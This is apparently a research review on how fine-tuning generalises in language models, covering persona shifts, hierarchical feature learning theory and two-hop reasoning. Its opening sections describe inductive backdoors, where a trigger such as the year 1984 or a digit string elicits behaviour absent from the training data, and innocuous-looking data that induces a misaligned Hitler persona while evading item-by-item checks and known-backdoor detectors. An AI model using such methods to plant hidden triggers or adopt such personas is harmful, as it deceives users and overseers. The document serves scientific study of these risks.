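Narrow training data can change a model's persona even when the data contain nothing bad. Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it names a bird species by a 19th-century name that is no longer current. The model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century. It said that the United States had 38 states, and it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In a similar experiment, they trained a model to use the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia, and it behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s.

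Another dataset consisted of 90 personal details that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each detail is harmless and the set doesn't uniquely identify him, but the fine-tuned model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. Someone who checked the details one at a time would find nothing to remove. Treutlein and colleagues had worried that a model could infer a hazardous fact that had been censored from its training data, and here a model inferred a character in a similar way.

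### Triggers that no example contains

A model can also infer when to act. In an ordinary backdoor, the training data contain both the trigger and the bad behaviour, so a careful reader could find them. Betley and colleagues built backdoors whose training data contain neither, which they call inductive backdoors.

In the main example, researchers fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film and its sequels. In the first film, which is set in 1984, the same actor plays a Terminator that is out to kill. When a prompt told the fine-tuned model that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals, even though the fine-tuning data never mentioned that year. The model had to infer which character the goals belonged to, then use its knowledge of the films to connect 1984 with the malevolent version.

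A second experiment used strings of digits that look random but contain a number in a fixed position. The training data paired each string with the behaviour of the US president of that number. The team left some presidents out of the training data, then tested whether the model would act like them when given strings containing their numbers. For example, "57201609" should make it act like Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president. In some training runs, the model never learned to do this. In the successful runs, its accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data.

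*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes a model with an inductive backdoor. When a prompt began with a certain date, the model favoured Israel and named Mossad as the best intelligence agency. Only two features consistently controlled this bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content. A set of features that controlled several ordinary backdoors had little effect on this one. A detector built from known backdoors could therefore miss an inductive one.

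### Why the broad persona wins

It isn't obvious why a model should learn "I live in the 19th century" from a list of birds. "Use old names for birds" fits the same data perfectly. Betley and colleagues explain this in terms of Bayes' rule:

P(persona | data) ∝ P(data | persona) × P(persona)

The first factor on the right measures how well a persona predicts the training data. The second, the prior, measures how readily the model would adopt that persona before training on the data.

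Three possible candidates are a modern assistant, a 19th-century persona, and an assistant that is 19th-century about birds and modern about everything else. As an illustration, if the modern assistant gave an old bird name one time in ten and the other two always did, then after 208 examples the first factor would be 10⁻²⁰⁸ for the modern assistant, which effectively rules it out, and 1 for the other two. If the prior favoured the 19th-century persona over the bird-specific assistant by a hundred to one, those odds would be the same after 208 examples or 20,000. Only examples about other subjects could distinguish the two.

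The explanation therefore depends on the prior, and the team gives two reasons it might favour the broad persona. First, earlier work by Turner and colleagues on bad medical advice found that narrow misalignment was more complex than broad misalignment, measured by the size of the trained parameters at equal training performance. Second, pre-training text includes many 19th-century speakers but presumably none who become 19th-century only when asked about birds, and a short fine-tuning run probably has to rely on representations the model already has.

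Another of their experiments fits this reasoning. They gave the Hitler examples a distinctive format and mixed them with ordinary, well-behaved examples, which made up 97% of the data. The model then behaved like Hitler when the format appeared and normally otherwise. Here the data contained evidence against the broad persona, and the model learned a conditional one.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) generalizes the idea by predicting that each training example will make the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. This also explains why a harmless reason for requesting insecure code prevents misalignment, since a helpful person would write insecure code for someone who needs it for a class.

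Almost any result can look sensible once we know it. Betley and colleagues say that explaining their results afterwards is different from predicting how a model will generalize from a new dataset, and they think a general predictive theory may be hard to find.

### Sports teams

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, with about a hundred examples each. If models infer a character from narrow data, the first copy should become more conservative and the second more liberal. Terry predicted this in advance, but the prediction failed.

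Both models' political answers changed after training. Both often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency 0 on a scale from 0 to 9, while the original model answered 5. But the two models changed in much the same way, and in no clear partisan direction. Both supported gun rights more than the original model did, and both supported abortion. When Terry asked them to defend their most extreme ratings, they sometimes contradicted themselves or produced nonsense.

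Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to give opinions, which the original model usually declines to do, or that fine-tuning may have made them less coherent. Training a third model on equally opinionated answers about something with no regional associations, such as favourite colours, would have helped to distinguish these explanations from an effect of the teams.

Later work by the same author and others included a control along those lines. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models to show each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or narcissism, and measured how the other traits changed. They also trained the models on neutral data that should bring out no particular trait, but even this shifted the models' character. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, became less caring towards users and refused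 fewer harmful requests.

The researchers scored predictions by rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect forecast of the ordering and 0 means no relation to it. Claude Opus 5.5, forecasting from descriptions of the traits, scored about 0.35. Assuming that a model would change as it had when trained on the other traits scored 0.58. Much of fine-tuning's effect on a model's character therefore has little to do with the content of the data. This could explain why Terry's two models changed together, although nobody has tested it on them.

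Some of the changes also went against what we would expect from human psychology. For example, training for cooperation made the models more willing to help with harmful requests. Hunter and colleagues call the persona selection model "directionally correct" but far from exhaustive.

Prediction works better when researchers have already measured a similar case. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe advice in one subject and tested them on others. After a standard statistical transformation of both rates, the rate of unsafe answers in the new subject rose with the rate in the trained one, and for each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fit all five models. Researchers have to fit this line before they can use it to predict how far a known behaviour will spread to a known subject, and it doesn't help them work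 out which unexpected behaviour to look for.

The wording of the training prompts also affects how widely a learned behaviour spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught two models behaviours such as mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 standing instructions. Behaviours learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. The more an instruction moved the model's internal activity away from its default, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that instruction, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two models.

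### New concept or old one?

Most of this evidence suggests that narrow fine-tuning selects a persona the model already learned in pre-training. Pre-training text is full of villains and 19th-century speakers, and adding a single feature to a well-behaved model can make it act like one of those villains. Training can also reverse the change quickly. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained their insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activity on particular questions before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to those questions would be afterward.

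Su and colleagues describe the character as something the model acquires during fine-tuning. However, their training answers came from a model instructed to act evil, and evil characters are common in pre-training text. Their results would look the same if fine-tuning had selected a character the model had already learned.

The persona-feature studies could not directly identify new concepts created by fine-tuning, because a sparse autoencoder trained beforehand can represent changes only in terms of the features already in its dictionary. A new concept would have gone undetected or appeared as a mixture of old ones. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest other tools that might reveal newly formed features. So we have good evidence that old personas can produce the effect, but much weaker evidence that no new concepts form alongside them.

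The connection between the assistant and the Terminator does seem to be new, because no document stated it. Once the model had inferred it, its behaviour in "1984" depended on it. The presidents experiment goes a little further, because the model had to learn which digits of a string matter before it could use its knowledge of presidents. That rule is easy to put into words, so it isn't one of Ruthenis's strange patterns. But the training loss showed no corresponding jump when the models learned it, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed it.

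## How gradient descent builds one feature on another

Theorists use small artificial problems to study how one feature forms out of another, because fine-tuning experiments reveal little about it. They choose the hidden structure of the data, train a network from scratch, and check at each stage how much of that structure the network has learned. Some of these problems are simple enough that theorists can prove results about them, which nobody has done for large language models.

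### Three inputs and their product

Suppose each input to a network is +1 or −1, chosen at random and independently of the others. The product x₁x₂ is 1 when the two inputs agree and −1 when they differ. Apart from the notation, this is the task from the opening section that no weighted sum can do. Now suppose the network has to predict x₁x₂x₃. A sensible way is to compute x₁x₂ and multiply the result by x₃. But the training examples contain only the inputs and the final answer, so it isn't obvious that gradient descent would ever learn to compute x₁x₂.

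To find out, take a candidate feature φ and a target g, and let the network output wφ, where the weight w starts at 0. If the loss is half the average of (wφ − g)², then its slope at w = 0 is

slope = −(average of φ × g)

The average of φ × g is the correlation between the feature and the target. If the correlation is zero, the slope is zero, and gradient descent leaves the weight unchanged.

For the feature x₁x₂ and the target x₁x₂x₃, φ × g is x₃, because the square of +1 or −1 is 1. Since x₃ is +1 as often as −1, the average is zero. The average is also zero for x₁x₃, x₂x₃ and each input by itself. The full product correlates with the target, but a network that combines two quantities at a time has to multiply two of the inputs first, and no product of two inputs lowers the loss.

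Now add two simpler terms, so that the target is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Multiplying this by x₁x₂ gives x₂ + 1 + x₃, which averages 1. The other two pairs still have a correlation of zero, so x₁x₂ is the only pair that gradient descent will pick up. With three inputs there are only eight cases, so we can check this by hand:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁x₂ | x₁x₂x₃ | x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
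| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The sum averages 1 in the four rows where x₁x₂ is 1, and −1 in the other four. The lone product averages 0 in both groups. Knowing x₁x₂ therefore helps to predict the sum but not the lone product.

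### Climbing the staircase

In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) call a sum like this a staircase, because each term multiplies the previous one by another input, and they trace how a network learns it. Each neuron in their network squares a weighted sum of its inputs, which is enough to multiply two of them, since (a + b)²/2 − 1 = ab when a and b are each +1 or −1. Every neuron outputs zero at the start, and training then adjusts the neurons one at a time.

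Suppose the target is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. A neuron connected to x₂ and a constant could learn to output x₂, but it learns nothing because x₂ has no correlation with the target. Another neuron, connected to x₁ and a constant, learns to output x₁, which leaves x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ as the error. Later, training reaches a neuron that receives x₁ from the x₁ neuron and x₂ from the input, and it learns x₁x₂. The remaining error is x₁x₂x₃, which a neuron that receives x₁x₂ and x₃ can remove with one more multiplication.

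The training examples give only the total, not the value of x₁x₂. The network learns that product anyway and then computes x₁x₂x₃ from it, so this is about the simplest case of one unstated feature stacked on another.

Abbe and colleagues also tried a larger case on a more ordinary network, with 30 inputs, five layers of 40 neurons and standard SGD. The network made no real progress when the target was only the product of ten inputs, but with the same settings it brought the error close to zero when the target was the ten-step staircase ending in that product. The team measured how much of each term was present in the network's output during training, and the terms appeared in order from shortest to longest.

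A rough count suggests why the difference is so large. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten inputs out of 30. With the lone product, a guess that gets nine right looks no better than one that gets none. On a staircase, the learner can find the inputs one at a time, so it has to consider at most 30 + 29 + … + 21 = 255 candidates. Gradient descent benefits from partial success in the same way, though it doesn't go through a list.

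Abbe and colleagues' theorem covers any target that is a sum of products with what they call the staircase property. Whenever a product of two or more inputs appears in the sum, the same product with one input removed must also appear, and no coefficient may be extremely large or small. The time and number of examples needed to learn such a target grow only polynomially with the number of inputs and terms. The network needs no special design. This matters because earlier work had shown that a carefully wired network can imitate practically any learning algorithm, but we can infer little from that about what ordinary networks do.

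The proof relies on some unusual choices, such as squared activations, sparse random connections, training one layer at a time, and setting small weights to zero after each neuron is trained. The team regards these as technical conveniences and, based on the experiments, conjectures that standard networks behave the same way.

When a staircase's lower steps are deleted, the shortest remaining product already involves many inputs. Some algorithms can still learn certain targets of this kind efficiently, but the team also conjectures that ordinary networks trained by gradient descent cannot. If that is right, a high-level concept can't form just because it would be useful in the end. The concepts below it must also lower the loss, each at the time when the network could learn it.

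### How higher layers repair lower ones

When a network is trained one layer at a time, each neuron's output is slightly wrong, and the next neuron builds on the error. Abbe and colleagues limited these errors by making each new neuron depend more on the raw inputs, which contain no noise, than on earlier neurons. They suspected that a network trained all at once wouldn't need this, because of an effect that Allen-Zhu and Li described in *Backward Feature Correction* (2020).

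Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate it with this target, where the inputs can be any numbers:

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

Ideally, the lower layers learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ and a higher layer reuses it in the squared term. But if the lower layers train alone, they fit whatever reduces the error, including parts of the squared term that they can only approximate. For example, they might learn (x₁² + √0.1·x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, which mixes x₃ into a feature that should involve only x₁. If training then froze those layers, the layers above would have to use the mixed feature.

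When all the layers train together, the higher layer gradually learns the squared term. This removes the term from the remaining error, so approximating it in the lower layers no longer reduces the error. Gradient descent therefore moves the lower layers back towards x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction. It happens by itself as long as the lower layers can still change.

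They found the same effect in a 34-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. When they trained the first 17 layers alone, froze them and then trained the rest, the network reached 75.2% accuracy. When they froze only the first nine of those layers and let the other eight adjust, it reached 79.2%, about the same as training all the layers together. The adjustments were small, with an average correlation above 0.9 between a neuron's weights before and after correction. So a feature that a researcher identifies partway through training may well still be recognisable later, although learning in much higher layers can change its details.

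Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a network of this kind can efficiently learn targets made of many quadratic functions, each applied to the results of earlier ones. A target with L levels is a polynomial of degree 2^L, and they know of no other simple algorithm that can learn it efficiently. The number of levels can grow with the number of inputs, d, but only more slowly than log log d, which is about 2.6 for a million inputs.

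The proof also requires an information gap, meaning that each level must contribute much less to the output than the level below it. Image recognition seems to have this property. On a similar set of photographs with ten classes, a network with two hidden layers classifies more than 75% correctly, and going from seven layers to eight adds less than one percentage point. Allen-Zhu and Li cite earlier experiments in which networks without this gap failed to learn hierarchically because their lower layers needed large corrections. If language models are similar, their highest-level concepts would matter mainly in a few hard cases, and someone testing a model on typical inputs could easily miss them.

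### When one level at a time is enough

Backward feature correction makes proofs difficult because every layer affects every other. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, ask when it is unnecessary, so that a network can learn one level, leave it fixed and move on to the next. They give three conditions:

1. The final output correlates with the lower-level parts of the target, so the lower layers have something to learn before the higher ones have learned anything.
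2. The signal that reaches the lower layers is clean. In other words, those layers won't pick up bits of the higher levels by mistake.
3. The features are weakly identifiable, which means that fitting the lower part of the target also produces features that the next level can use.

Allen-Zhu and Li's polynomial fails the condition about a clean signal, which is why it needs repairs. A target that meets all three conditions is

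x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) + x₅x₆

where each input is again +1 or −1. The pair x₁x₂ has a correlation of 1 with this target, so the network has a reason to learn it. The four-input term has no correlation with any pair, so it can't distort what the lower layer learns. And since different pairs have no correlation with each other, only one set of weights on the pairs fits best. Once the network has the pairs, it can treat x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ as if they were two fresh random inputs, because they don't overlap. Learning their product is then the same problem as before with one level fewer.

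Here the network combines two learned features into a third. This is closer to what people usually mean by concepts building on concepts than a strict staircase, in which each step adds only one raw input to a learned feature. Ren and colleagues argue this example informally and give a full proof only for the artificial language described below.

They present the conditions as sufficient but don't claim they are necessary. A network might learn a hierarchy without meeting them, as Allen-Zhu and Li's does. They also note that the signal is almost automatically clean when the training data include the intermediate results, as in worked solutions. But a concept learned from written-out steps is explicit in the data, so stacks of implicit concepts don't get this help.

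### An artificial language with hidden levels

Sums of products are very different from text. Ren's proof and much related theory use the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial language with a randomly drawn grammar. It has L hidden levels above the visible tokens, and each level has its own vocabulary of v symbols. Each hidden symbol has m rules, and each rule replaces it with a particular sequence of s symbols from the level below. Generating a string starts with one symbol at the top level. One of its rules is applied at random, and the same is done to each resulting symbol, level by level, down to the tokens. The learner sees only the finished string, which has s^L tokens.

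*Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) gives a small grammar with L = 2, v = 2, m = 2 and s = 3. In it, the top symbol α can become (a, a, b) or (a, b, a), and the symbol a can become (0, 0, 0) or (1, 0, 1). If b can become (0, 1, 1), then α can produce the string 000101011 by way of (a, a, b). The string contains neither a nor α. They are latents, and a network that represents them has learned implicit concepts. If it computes α from its representations of a and b, then α is a stacked concept.

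Korchinski and colleagues call (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) synonyms because they have the same parent. Swapping one for the other never affects the rest of the string, so both have the same statistical relationship to everything around them. A learner can therefore discover the hidden symbols by tallying what tends to appear near each triple, grouping the triples with matching tallies, and treating each group as one symbol. Similarly, people can work out that two unfamiliar words mean much the same thing by noticing that they appear in the same contexts.

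With limited data, the tallies are noisy, so the learner can tell two groups apart only if a triple's parent affects the thing being tallied strongly enough. That effect weakens with distance. Each rule on the path between them is a random choice among m expansions, and averaging over those expansions leaves only about 1/√m of the effect. The noise in an average falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so each unresolved rule on the path, by making the effect √m times smaller, multiplies the data needed by m.

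### What each level costs

The number of examples needed to learn a level depends on what the network is learning to predict. A network that predicts tokens, as language models do, can identify the hidden symbols just above the tokens by relating a triple to a token in a neighbouring triple. The path between them involves three rules: the one that produced the triple, the one that produced the two parents, and the one that produced the neighbouring triple. This takes about v·m³ examples, where the extra factor v reflects the size of the vocabulary.

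For the next level up, the network can read the string in terms of the symbols it has just learned. But it still has to predict a raw token, which is now one rule further away, so the cost rises to v·m⁴. In general, level l costs about

v · m^(l+2)

Alternatively, the network can predict its own latents. Once it has learned the symbols of one level, it predicts the neighbouring symbols of that level instead of the tokens beneath them. The path then always contains three rules, and learning each level takes about v·m³ samples.

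For a grammar with v = 8, m = 4 and L = 5, the numbers of examples are:

| Level | Predicting tokens | Predicting own latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 512 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 512 |
| 3 | 8,192 | 512 |
| 4 | 32,768 | 512 |

When the network predicts its own latents, the same 512 or so examples can be used to learn all four levels. The table stops at level 4 because no amount of unlabelled text can reveal the top symbols. The top symbols are equally likely, and so are all their rules, so nothing in the strings indicates which sequences belong to the same top symbol. The figures leave out constant factors and logarithms, so they show how the number of examples needed compares between levels, but don't estimate how many a real network would need.

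Under token prediction, the height of the stack therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. With m = 4, a thousand times more data adds about five levels. But strings also get longer with depth. If s = 3, each extra level triples the length of the string and quadruples the data needed. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) accordingly describes the data requirement as polynomial in the size of the input.

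The order of difficulty reverses if the network is trained to predict a label for each string's top symbol. The lowest hidden symbols are then the furthest from the target, so they are the hardest to learn, and the network needs about m^L examples in total. Ren and colleagues prove this case for a network that matches the shape of the tree and trains one layer at a time. Low and high levels can therefore both be hard to learn, because either can be far from the training signal.

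In Ren's proof, the network learns roughly a list of probabilities for each triple, with one probability for each possible label. Synonyms get nearly the same list and other triples get different ones, so the list can stand in for the hidden symbol, which the network can't recover exactly from labelled strings. This matters for anyone who wants to read a network's concepts, because even when a concept corresponds to something real in the data, the network's version may take a form that nobody would have guessed from the grammar.

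### Learning from one's own latents

Korchinski and colleagues support the claim that predicting latents takes fewer examples in three ways, with evidence of varying strength. They have a proof for an algorithm that isn't a neural network. The algorithm tallies the neighbours of each sequence, sorts the tallies into v groups, replaces each sequence with its group number, and repeats. The proof assumes that all allowed sequences are about equally common and that symbols with different meanings have sufficiently different neighbours. In simulations with L = 5, s = 3 and v = 8, the number of examples needed grew roughly as m to the power 3.1 ± 0.3, which agrees with the predicted power of 3.

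They then built a neural network in which each module predicts neighbouring symbols, groups the predictions, and passes the groups to the next module. Trained by gradient descent, the network followed the same rule. Deepening the grammar from three levels to seven didn't increase the number of examples it needed. The network also worked when they blocked the gradient between modules, so that each module learned only from its own level.

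The most interesting case is data2vec, an existing training method with no explicit levels. It uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The student receives a string with 15% of the tokens hidden and is trained to predict the teacher's internal activity at those positions. The teacher receives the whole string, and its weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. At first, the teacher's activity mostly reflects the tokens, so the student learns the lowest hidden symbols. As the teacher's weights catch up with the student's, its activity starts to carry those symbols too, and the student learns the level above in order to predict them.

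This progression isn't built into data2vec, but the experiments are consistent with it. Korchinski and colleagues trained networks on grammars with four levels, then tested whether a probe could read the top symbol from their activity. The number of examples needed grew as m^2.8, again close to the third power. Transformers of the same size trained to predict hidden tokens needed far more data, in line with the theoretical prediction of v·m^(L+1). With enough data, data2vec's representations of synonyms also moved closer together at every level. The explanation is not a proof, because it assumes that gradient descent will find any correlation strong enough to stand out from the noise.

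People have written a limited amount of text, and token prediction needs a growing multiple of it for each new level. A training method that predicts latents might learn more levels from the same text. Korchinski and colleagues suggest comparing data2vec with next-token prediction at different amounts of data, which would be a useful test of whether this advantage carries over to models of real language.

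### Every level comes from the data

These results support one part of Ruthenis's claim, that a learned concept can become a component of the next. Gradient descent repeatedly builds features on other features, and it doesn't need documents that state the intermediate ones. For some of these problems, this is the only known efficient way to learn the target.

The same theory does not support the idea that the stack drifts away from the data. In the Random Hierarchy Model, each level the network learns is a variable that helped produce the strings, and in the staircase, each product is a term of the target. Each level also needs its own training signal. The neuron that could have computed x₂ stayed blank because x₂ had no correlation with the target, even though x₂ is an input and would have been easy to compute.

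The analysis of data2vec suggests that a network that predicts its own latents won't drift, even though it creates its own targets. Each round of learning works because the teacher's activity contains something that the student can't yet predict from the visible tokens. After the highest learnable level, there is nothing new of that kind. Korchinski and colleagues expect that the network might then collapse and give the same representation to every input, rather than invent a further level.

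These models are a weak test for drift, however, because the theorists put nothing into the data except the hierarchy and judge a network by whether it recovers that hierarchy. Such a study could easily overlook extra features that don't increase the loss. Setting small weights to zero, as Abbe and colleagues do, would also remove some by-products that a real network might keep. The contaminated feature in Allen-Zhu and Li's example belongs to no level of the target. It disappears if the network learns the higher level properly, but otherwise it could persist indefinitely.

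Real text is also messier than the artificial language, in which the tree always has the same shape, every sequence has exactly one parent, and no rule can call itself. Some evidence suggests the comparison is still worthwhile. Favero used grammars of this type to predict a sudden transition in how diffusion models generate data, which they do by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Favero then confirmed the prediction for both images and text, which suggests that real data are built from parts within parts to some degree. This doesn't establish how many levels there are, or whether language models acquire their skills in the order the theory predicts.

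A level that comes from the data can have no name. People have no word for the product of ten inputs in the staircase experiment, and the clustering algorithm returns the hidden symbols of the random grammar only as numbered groups. The researchers can still check what the network has learned because they have the list of rules.

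## Whether language models reuse what they have newly learned

A small network trained on the staircase problems can be shown to compute one unstated feature from another. This is harder to show in a language model, because nobody has a list of the features needed to fit its training data. Researchers have instead studied how one well-understood circuit forms, or taught an already trained model two things separately and then asked it a question that requires both.

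### A circuit that needs two layers

The circuit is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story introduces "Captain Okafor" and the word "Captain" appears again several pages later, "Okafor" is a good guess for the next word, even if the name never occurred in the training data.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads. An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. At each position it computes a query, which is a short list of numbers, and compares it with a similar list, the key, at every earlier position. It then copies mainly from the positions whose keys match the query. Induction takes two of these heads:

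1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies to each position some information about the token just before it. The position of "Okafor" now carries the mark "preceded by Captain".
2. When the text reaches "Captain" again, an induction head in a later layer matches this word against the marks. The match is at "Okafor", so the head copies "Okafor" to the current position and makes it more likely as the next word.

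Without the mark, the induction head would have nothing to match, since "Okafor" doesn't resemble "Captain". The two heads must also be in different layers, because all the heads in a layer read the activity from before that layer changes it.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) summarises what researchers know about how induction heads and previous-token heads form. A transformer with one layer of attention heads can learn patterns such as "after B comes C, if A appeared earlier", but not induction. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers and found that all those with more than one layer suddenly became better at using earlier text after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Their measure of this ability rose from below 0.15 to about 0.4, regardless of model size. Induction heads formed at the same time as this jump,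 and previous-token heads formed before them.

The previous-token head forms before there is an induction head to use it, probably because it is useful even without one, since the last two words predict the next one better than the last word alone. This fits the staircase theory, in which each level has to lower the loss when it forms.

So language models stack one learned feature on another in ordinary pre-training. But this stack has only two levels, and both are easy to describe. It also doesn't show whether a model can take any new concept it learns and use it in further computations.

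### Chaining functions learned from examples

The Functions task of Treutlein and colleagues included a direct test of whether models reuse what they have newly learned. Suppose a model has learned from separate examples that one random name stands for the function 3x and another for x − 1. It must then give the output of code that applies the first function to 5 and the second to the result. The model has to answer 14 immediately, without first writing down 15.

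The models could not do this without practice, so the team fine-tuned them on combinations of eight of the 19 functions. These included applying one function to another's output, adding or subtracting two outputs, and adding a constant. The team then tested the models on the same type of question, using functions they had seen only one at a time.

The models beat the baseline by 6% when they had to apply one function to another's output, and by 20% when they had to add or subtract the outputs of two functions. The baseline measured how often a model's answers matched the correct answers for other inputs. Treutlein and colleagues call this a weak but statistically significant ability to combine latent values. Adding may be easier because the network can compute both outputs at the same time, while chaining needs the first output before it can compute the second.

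The fine-tuned models did better overall than a GPT-3.5 model that was instead given examples of the functions in its prompt, but they were worse at chaining functions. They could define most of these functions, so the difficulty seems to lie in using what they had learned.

### Two facts from separate documents

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, studied the same problem with facts. A two-hop question, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", requires two lookups, from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. But a correct answer doesn't prove that the model made both lookups, because it might have memorised the answer from a document that mentions all three.

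To rule this out, they made up 693 chains of facts about fictional people. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 chains, the training data included the separate facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps. For the other 243, the data included only the separate facts. The test consisted of the two-hop questions about these 243 chains, such as where Russ's spouse was born.

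All four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) learned the separate facts. They also did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two open models, the correct answer was no more probable than an answer taken at random from another question. The models therefore showed no sign of partial success, even after training on 450 worked cases.

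Adding a training signal that pushed a middle layer of Llama to represent the person in between, Hay in the example, didn't help either. But models could answer immediately if both facts appeared in the same training document, if both appeared in the prompt, or if the model had learned one of them in pre-training. For example, after training on the made-up fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model can often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

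This explains why the models in the Locations experiment could name a typical food of City 50337, since they had already learned which dishes are typical of France. It also supports Byrnes's account that fine-tuning adds a pointer to a concept the model already has.

Unlike implicit concepts, Balesni's facts are each stated outright in the training documents, so the experiment tests whether models can combine new knowledge in general. If they can't combine two facts they can recite perfectly, we should not assume that they can freely combine concepts they have only inferred.

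### Knowing a fact and being able to use it

Other experiments also show that models can store facts in a form that is hard to use. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model memorised made-up biographies almost perfectly in pre-training. Fine-tuning then taught it to answer questions about half of the people, but it scored close to zero on the other half, even after seeing each person's details 1,350 times. Pre-training on more varied versions of the biographies improved the results, so performance depended on how the model had stored the facts.

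*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts from "inert" ones, which a model can recall but which don't help it generalize in a given task. In the experiments, a model was fine-tuned on an arbitrary new association, such as Paris with "crab", then tested on whether it extended the association to Munich. The best predictor of generalization was whether the relevant facts were linearly readable before fine-tuning, so that a weighted sum of the model's activity could pick them out. Whether the model could recall the facts was a weaker predictor.

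In *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt looked for the parts of a network that let it use a new fact. They distinguish components that store the fact, components that bring the right query to it, and components that turn the retrieved information into an answer. They call the last two groups extractive structures. For example, if a model trained on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" is asked what language people speak in John Doe's city, later components have to turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese".

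They taught OLMo-7B, an open model, new facts about 20 invented people and 20 cities, and scored it by the rank of the correct answer among 20 options. A score of 0 means that the correct answer always came top, and guessing gives about 9.5. In one set of questions, the new fact came first in the chain, as with John Doe's language. In the other it came last: the model learned which person was associated with Tokyo, and then had to name the person associated with the city where a certain landmark stands. Some training runs froze part of the network so that the new facts had to go elsewhere:

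| Layers frozen during training | Average rank, new fact first | Average rank, new fact last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First two thirds | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last third | 0.10 | 6.60 |

The model learned the facts themselves perfectly in all of these runs, so either part of the network can store a fact. But if John Doe's city is stored in the late layers, the components that turn a city into a language have already run and can't use it. A fact that comes last in the chain has to be stored late, after the network has identified the city in the question.

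Feng and colleagues also tested how a model acquires extractive structures. They invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and assigned each city an animal. If John Doe "dax" Tokyo and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe "wug" the tiger. The training data gave a city and an animal for each of 80 people, but never stated which animal went with which city. The researchers then taught the model the cities of 20 new people and tested whether it could infer their animals.

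The model could do this if it had learned the 80 people's cities before their animals, or both mixed together. It failed if it had learned the animals first, even though it had learned all the training facts equally well. This is because a model can learn to get from a city to an animal only if it already has the city available when it trains on the animal. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a stacked concept, because the model used an unstated link between cities and animals together with facts it learned later.

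A further test checked whether the link between cities and animals still held when the people's cities were different. The researchers took the weight changes from training a model on the animals after it had learned the cities, and added them to another model that had learned different cities for the same 80 people. The average rank of the animals matching these other cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. Much of what the first model had learned was therefore a reusable way to get from a city to its animal, although it had also memorised some of the original pairs.

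It isn't fully clear why this worked when Balesni's models failed. One possible reason is that the city-animal link formed as the last step of a chain, because the training examples started from a person. Balesni's models mostly learned Hay's birthplace from questions that mentioned Hay by name, and may have stored it where only the written name could activate it. Feng and colleagues also used fewer facts and a more forgiving score, but the score can't fully explain the difference, since Balesni's models gave the correct answers no extra probability.

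### Two new skills in one prompt

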